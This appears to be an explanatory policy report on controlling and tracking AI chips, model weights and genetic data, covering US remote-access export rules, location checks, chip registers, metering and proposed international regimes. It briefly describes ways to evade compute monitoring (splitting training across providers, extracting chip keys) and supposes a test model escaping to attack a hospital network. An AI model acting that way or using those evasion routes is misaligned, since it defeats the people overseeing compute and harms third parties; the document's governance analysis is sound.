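Eight days later the bureau put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to supply them with controlled items, and officials will normally refuse it. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) points out that the listing is not a criminal conviction. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any chips.

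### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. Suppose a company in Shenzhen uses the internet to train a model on chips in a Norwegian data centre. No chip enters China, so a customs officer or a location check would find nothing wrong.

The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for such arrangements. It applies when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so the Shenzhen company could not avoid the rule by renting through a German subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications case by case.

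If the Norwegian data centre takes on the Shenzhen customer only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that don't may face restrictions on future supplies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both the Diffusion Rule and China's draft catalogue. The November rule therefore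 covers data centres far smaller than a developer needs to train a leading model.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip supplies.

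To comply, a data centre has to find out a good deal about its remote customers:

- who they are, and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them
- how much computing power they use, added up across any data centres that the operator runs as a linked system
- what they use it for, because the rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts
- whether any of this has changed since they signed up.

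Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Ownership is harder to establish, especially when a reseller stands between the data centre and the real user. The bureau will have no running list of who is using which chips, and will learn about customers mainly when an operator applies for a licence or an investigator asks for the operator's records.

A customer can also split its work. If it rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies, it would apparently stay below the threshold at each one. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an earlier open-weight model, as 58 smaller jobs. Slow connections between sites make this difficult for the largest models. Startups have trained models across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but those models had at most 10 billion weights, and Kimi K3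 has 280 times as many.

The rule also carries some legal risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks several of the rule's statements about whether past services were legal could be contested. Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide but also supports legislation that would give it a clearer legal basis.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). It works like this:

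1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark. Several landmarks can narrow down the area.

For example, a chip that answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the signal would need at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Malaysia, and the delay alone would not show which.

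Locating a chip by timing its reply is harder to fool than GPS, because a smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up. The main danger is that someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine, which attacks on Intel and AMD processors in 2025 suggest might be possible. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. That should prompt a visit, but the chip may just have broken down.

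Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. He cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A version that resists physical tampering would need more research.

Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it released in May 2026 as a free service for monitoring the health of large groups of chips. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The tool then covered just over 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number that American officials have approved for sale to China alone.

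The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia staff privately told Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the company's November announcement makes the association's objection harder to defend.

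A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported chips to have a "security mechanism" that helps officials tell whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could require location signals, but it could also accept periodic audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who expects an inspection can move the evidence beforehand. The dummy servers in the March indictment support this objection. A signed reply from a chip would be better evidence than the sight of a server, because a dummy server has no key to sign with. In November negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

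### Registers and counters

A chip register would resemble the accounts that states keep of nuclear material:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and records the first buyer.
2. Each holder reports when it sells, moves or destroys the chip.
3. Inspectors visit a site, pick numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If an operator had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips, an inspector who looked for 30 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The same check would miss a copied model, since the original would still be there. Ansari also rates registers as near-term, and notes that officials can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes.

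On-chip reporting, or metering, would measure how much work a chip does:

1. A counter inside the chip adds up the operations it performs.
2. The chip signs the total and sends it to an authority.
3. The authority compares the total with what the owner has declared.
4. In stricter versions, the authority gives the chip an allowance, and the chip slows down or stops when it runs out.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably falsify them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in early 2027, it would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035.

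The ratings below are Ansari's, based on published research.

| Measure | What an authority learns | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on a site that day | Deployable now | Takes a lot of staff |
| Customer identity checks | Who rents the chips and who owns the customer | Near-term | Customers can split their orders |
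| Location checks by software | Roughly where a working chip is | Near-term | No reply from disconnected chips |
| Chip register | The last reported holder | Near-term | Holders may not report a sale |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Remote shut-off | Nothing directly, but it can disable a diverted chip | Needs research and development | Other states are unlikely to accept it |

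Remote shut-off faces a serious political objection. Many governments already resented losing two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and a foreign power that could switch off their data centres would have more power over them. Researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

### What a tracked chip does not reveal

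If officials knew that a data centre in Frankfurt had 24 H100s, the chips' serial numbers and location would not show whether they were running Kimi K3, a stolen copy of a closed model or a weather forecast. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. A group this size is also only about 3 per cent of the November rule's threshold, so a Chinese company could rent it without anyone needing a licence.

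Officials could learn a little more by monitoring the machines' power consumption, network traffic and similar signs. In tests with cooperative data centres, software used these signs to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even if it remained accurate, it could detect that a customer was training AI but not identify the model.

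Chips with protected memory could in principle also attest to which weights they have loaded. Ansari thinks this is not ready for large models, partly because current systems cannot verify work spread over many chips. Attestation would also need the owner's cooperation.

Chip tracking is least useful for small open-weight models, which people can run on laptops. The proposed registers and location checks concern the most advanced chips in data centres, so they would not cover a virologist or a hacker working at home.

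Chips therefore offer a better way to limit who can make a leading model than to follow copies of one.

### Cheaper training and Chinese chips

Chip controls weaken as developers learn to do more with less computation. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computation that went into training the original model, so a user of an open-weight model needs few chips to adapt it. Distillation produces capable models that need less computation to train and run. A model can also give better answers without further training if it runs for longer on each question.

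Leading developers have doubled the computing power used for their largest models about every six months. Chip controls may therefore keep a rival from gaining the newest abilities for a while, even though those abilities later take little computing power to achieve. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it was very capable despite the controls but remained behind the best closed American models in the July 2026 hacking tests.

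China's own chips are a more lasting problem. Nvidia's software does not run on them, and their makers have no reason to join an American register. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in important parts of chipmaking, and another that its recent chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The assessments may differ partly because one concerns manufacturing and the other design, and a country can design a good chip but still struggle to make it in large numbers. American controls on chipmaking machines, especially those that print the finest circuits, are meant to keep large-scale production difficult for China.

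Jensen Huang argues that bans on chip sales make Chinese competitors stronger. He has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but Ansari cites a game-theory study that also found that very strict controls can speed up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones are easy to evade. This is a particular risk for slower measures such as secure counters. By the time they were in most new chips, perhaps in the early 2030s, the United States and its allies might have lost their near-monopoly on the chips that matter.

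### Sequencing machines

Governments would gain much less from tracking DNA sequencers than from tracking AI chips. Training a leading AI model takes months on thousands of chips, whereas one large modern sequencer can read more than 20,000 human genomes a year. At that rate it would pass the American rule's threshold of 100 people in about two days. China also has its own supplier, MGI, and some sequencers from other makers fit in a pocket. A laboratory needs the sequencer only once for each sample, and can then copy and analyse the data on ordinary computers for decades.

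## Could states agree on a shared regime and verify it?

States sometimes agree on a rule they have no way to check. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because officials feared inspectors would learn American companies' secrets.

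A shared regime for AI models or genetic data could fail in the same way even if governments wanted the same rules, which they currently do not.

### What governments want

The Trump administration restricts AI exports on its own authority but opposes joint rules. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that he would not allow regulation that stifled AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". The Turkish version is a clearer rejection of a treaty, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also interpreted the speech as rejecting global regulation.

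Trump also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, so he may accept narrow agreements. On the same trip, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, since a foreign observer can't see whether a person or a program chose a target.

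Xi has spoken more favorably about cooperation. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports his view that AI must develop under human control, and in Shenzhen he called for data to move more easily across borders. But China's own rules restrict the movement of genetic data. A joint limit on open-weight models would also hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. For human genomes, American law names China as a country of concern, and neither government seems likely to let the other inspect its biobanks.

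The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act. It requires a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. But Ansari points out that regulators in the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on developers' own figures for computation, with no independent technical check. According to Gomes, removing a model's safeguards also takes so little computation that someone who does this to an open-weight model may never reach a threshold that makes them answerable for it.

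Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Most other states have no leading developer and worry more about losing access than about leaks. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these states negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that make the models, because the companies and governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. These states often cannot rent computers for AI within their own borders. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those had the chips that AI models need.

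These states would have little reason to join a regime that only protected the lead of two powers. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably need a comparable offer, such as hosted access that the supplier could not withdraw without notice. For genetic data, many of the same governments would ask for payment, which they have so far had trouble collecting through the Cali Fund.

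### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The first talks took place as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives officials a regular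 occasion to meet, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly which incidents count or what each side must tell the other. The two statements do not mention registers of models, transfers of weights, inspections or genetic data.

If an American developer's test model escaped and attacked a hospital network in Wuhan, the White House could warn Beijing at once, and both governments would benefit. But if the developer found that someone had stolen its weights and suspected Chinese intelligence, a warning would reveal to Beijing how much the Americans knew. A channel for such warnings is therefore better suited to accidents and criminals than to espionage.

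Some commentators have compared such a regime to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 to exchange messages in a crisis. The hotline did not count or limit missiles. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and each checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the files inside a data centre.

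### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
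- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The last aim comes closest to tracking, but the announcement does not explain how to achieve it and mentions neither model weights nor genetic data. Incident reports could cover stolen weights if the negotiators chose to include them.

Burnham hopes to reach agreement on the compact in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Trump could block the compact, or sign it and do little to carry it out. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

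Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which requires only their consent. British and American testers had already examined Kimi K3 together in July. Shared testing would help governments learn what a model can do and decide which models are worth tracking, but it wouldn't help them locate copies.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material in more than 180 states. Its safeguards work roughly like this:

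1. The state declares how much nuclear material each site holds, and reports what arrives and leaves.
2. Inspectors weigh the material, take samples and compare the result with the declaration.
3. They put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material since the last visit.
4. They come back, sometimes at short notice. In states that have accepted broader rules drawn up in 1997, they may also visit other places and take swabs for traces of undeclared work.

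The second step is bookkeeping. If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. If inspectors find 82, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But measurements are never exact. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, so the agency also needs the seals and cameras.

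A state can account correctly for its declared nuclear material and still run a secret weapons programme. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found the material in order, while Iraq was working on a nuclear bomb in places it had not declared. The discovery of that work after the 1991 Gulf War led to broader inspection rules.

A developer could easily declare a model to inspectors by giving them a hash of its weights, which would identify the exact file without revealing anything about how the model works. A biobank could do the same with its genome files.

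The bookkeeping is where the method breaks down, because a secret copy would leave all the declared ones in place.

Seals have partial equivalents, such as a signed log of everyone who opened a file or a protected chip that records which weights it has loaded. Ansari argues that inspectors should want equipment that shows signs of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than equipment that nobody can break into. This is a more realistic standard, but inspectors would learn less from a broken seal on a server than from one on a drum of uranium. They can weigh the uranium that is left, but after a break-in at a data centre they may know only that the model weights could now be anywhere.

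Searching for undeclared copies is the least promising step. A copied dataset leaves no trace on the building where it is kept, whereas enriching uranium takes large machines and leaves particles that a swab can pick up. Ansari notes that infrared cameras can find undeclared data centres by their heat, which would help in a search for secret training but would not show which models the computers were running.

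### What banks ask their customers

Money in a bank account is also a computer record, but governments can track much of it because it passes through banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the standards. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. When they send money abroad, they must also pass on the names of the payer and the recipient, a requirement known as the travel rule.

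Countries adopt FATF's standards through their own laws rather than by treaty. Members review one another and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat payments from those countries with more suspicion, and the threat of this has led more than 200 countries and territories to promise to comply. A tracking regime could use the same method to recruit reluctant states without first negotiating a treaty.

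For AI models, cloud companies and hosting platforms would take on the banks' role. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari describes a proposal in which a cloud company would add up the hours each customer uses its chips and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not look at the customer's data or code, which partly answers the objection that such checks amount to surveillance, but it would still hold a list of names that a government could demand.

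The comparison with money is seriously flawed because someone who downloads a model needs the platform only once and can then share copies of it. A customer who sends £1,000 no longer has it, and the recipient normally needs a bank to spend it. Cryptocurrency is a closer match. FATF extended the travel rule to exchanges in 2019, but people with private wallets can still pay one another directly, much as people can share an open-weight model.

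Most dirty money gets through even though banks check for it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The checks also harm innocent customers, because banks have often dropped charities and customers in poor countries rather than pay to investigate them. A cloud company might drop a university in Lagos for the same reason.

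Genetic data has fewer natural intermediaries, because a hospital that sequences its own patients can email the results to a partner directly.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed recent proposal for a verified agreement. It includes a full draft, which is designed to stop the development of new models rather than track copies of existing ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction.

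The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other powers. The rules would depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The prohibition would start at a hundredth of the computing threshold in the Diffusion Rule and in China's draft catalogue. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody would be allowed to train another model on that scale.

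Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips, and members would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building, where inspectors would at first have continuous access to them.

The 16-chip limit makes sense for controlling training. Sixteen chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would pass the lower threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the upper one. The limit is far too high for controlling copies, because 16 H100s have a combined 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run the compressed version of Kimi K3 that takes up about 0.9 terabytes. A criminal group could therefore keep using the model in an unmonitored building. This is largely deliberate, since the draft is meant to preserve access to existing AI.

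Developers can also improve models through better algorithms, so the draft would restrict research. Members would check compliance partly by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers. The objection about surveillance is strongest here, because officials would be monitoring what people study. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would be narrow, but they would cover some work on machine learning and could expand.

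They also acknowledge that the agreement would end the American lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller would probably reject the agreement.

States that stayed outside a shared regime could undermine it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States alone stopped development, and that another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They propose pressuring outsiders through sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting dangerous projects if that failed. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen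 a year later supports their assessment.

Ansari looks at several such proposals, including an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a global "pause button" with caps on computation. All of them depend on checks that work between rival states, such as secure counters inside chips, and these checks are the least developed kind. A suspicious foreign government has no reason to believe the billing records that cloud companies already keep.

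Gomes would also like an institution similar to the IAEA, but wants its hardware checks to make it safer to distribute open-weight models widely, so that poorer countries could keep using them. The two proposals would need some of the same inspectors, but their supporters would disagree about what the inspectors should allow.

### Five more modest designs

Governments could also start with a smaller arrangement. The table compares five designs by whether states could define the item, detect a transfer, attribute a copy, make the holder respond, and bring in enough participants.

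| Design | Define | Detect | Attribute | Respond | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of frontier models | By computation or test results | No | Easier with reference data | Only known developers | The United States and China could start |
| Declared custody of closed weights | By naming the files | At declared sites only | Good if each site has a marked copy | Until a copy leaves | Developers' countries and those with data centres |
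| Mutual recognition of licences | Only if lists match | Lawful transfers only | Little help | Exporters and licensed recipients | States with similar laws |
| Notice of leaks | Needs an agreed meaning of "leak" | Only if the owner notices | Lets states combine evidence | Early removal from platforms | Useful even with two |
| Secure shared access to genetic data | By naming the collection | Within the system | Good, from access logs | Suspension of access | Owners and users of the data |

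A register would list each model above some threshold, with its developer, its size and the places authorised to hold its weights. The developer could deposit a hash and the model's answers to a set of test questions, which would help investigators recognise a stolen copy without giving the register's staff anything worth stealing. China's draft rules would collect some of this information for exports. The main weakness is omission, because an army that trained a model in secret would be unlikely to register it. For an open-weight model, the register would also be out of date within minutes of release.

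Declared custody is the nearest equivalent to nuclear safeguards. A developer would name every data centre that held a closed model's weights, and inspectors would examine the logs, the locks and the limits on outgoing data. This raises the hardest problem of commercial secrecy. A Chinese inspector at OpenAI might learn how the company trains its models, and spies could use the list of sites to find the weights. Inspectors could instead run software that both sides had examined and that reported only whether a site had kept to the rules. Each government would then have to make sure the other had not tampered with the software.

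Allies could try custody first. An American developer that keeps model weights in Norway might let Norwegian officials inspect the site and share their findings with Washington. This would give both governments practice while mistakes would do little harm. It would not show whether the method could withstand a government determined to cheat.

Mutual recognition would reduce the number of licences companies need. If the United States licensed an American developer to send closed model weights to a firm in Munich, Germany would accept the licence and enforce its conditions, and the firm would not need separate German permission to pass the weights to its Paris office. Participating states could also tell one another when they refused a licence, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do. But exporters might apply in whichever country was most lenient, and smugglers would bypass licensing.

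Such a system could easily end up limited to rich countries. Governments could partly address this by promising every participant notice before withdrawing a licence, roughly the guarantee Woodward and Rogoyski want. American and Chinese lists could even match on paper, since both governments have drafted rules with the same computation threshold, but neither government is likely to trust the other's licences.

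The cheapest regime would have states notify each other of leaks. A developer that discovered a theft would tell its government, which would pass on a hash and a set of test questions so that platforms elsewhere could recognise the file. Speed matters most. The EU's 2025 code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. That deadline is short by regulatory standards, but Meta's first LLaMA model spread in less time once someone had posted it.

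A company may prefer to stay silent about a theft to protect its share price, so a government would have to treat prompt reports leniently. Other governments would struggle to prove that a state had concealed a leak unless a copy surfaced later. Still, rivals sometimes cooperate when the leak does not embarrass anyone too powerful. In April 2026, Chinese officials helped remove listings of UK Biobank's data from Alibaba's websites, although no agreement obliged them to.

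Scientists often don't need their own copy of genetic data, so states have a better option than tracking copies. Suppose a researcher in Nairobi wants to study a rare disease in Kenyan, Danish and Japanese patients. Each country could keep its genomes on its own secure computers and run the researcher's program there. Staff would check the results and release only totals, which the researcher would combine. The three governments would have to agree on data formats, who counts as a legitimate researcher and which results could be released.

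This design requires the least trust between governments. Denmark can read its own logs and suspend a user without inspecting anything in Kenya. States also have a reason to join, because they lose access to the data if they stay out. With an AI treaty, a state that stays out may gain by carrying on while others stop.

This arrangement still has drawbacks. Kenya might not be able to afford the computers and staff, and would then depend on a richer partner to hold its citizens' genomes. A government that runs such a system could use it to identify suspects or dissidents, so the people whose DNA it contains would need legal protection from their own state. Current US rules would keep most scientists in China out of American collections, even if they never took a copy. The arrangement would also do little for plain virus sequences, which are easy to reproduce.
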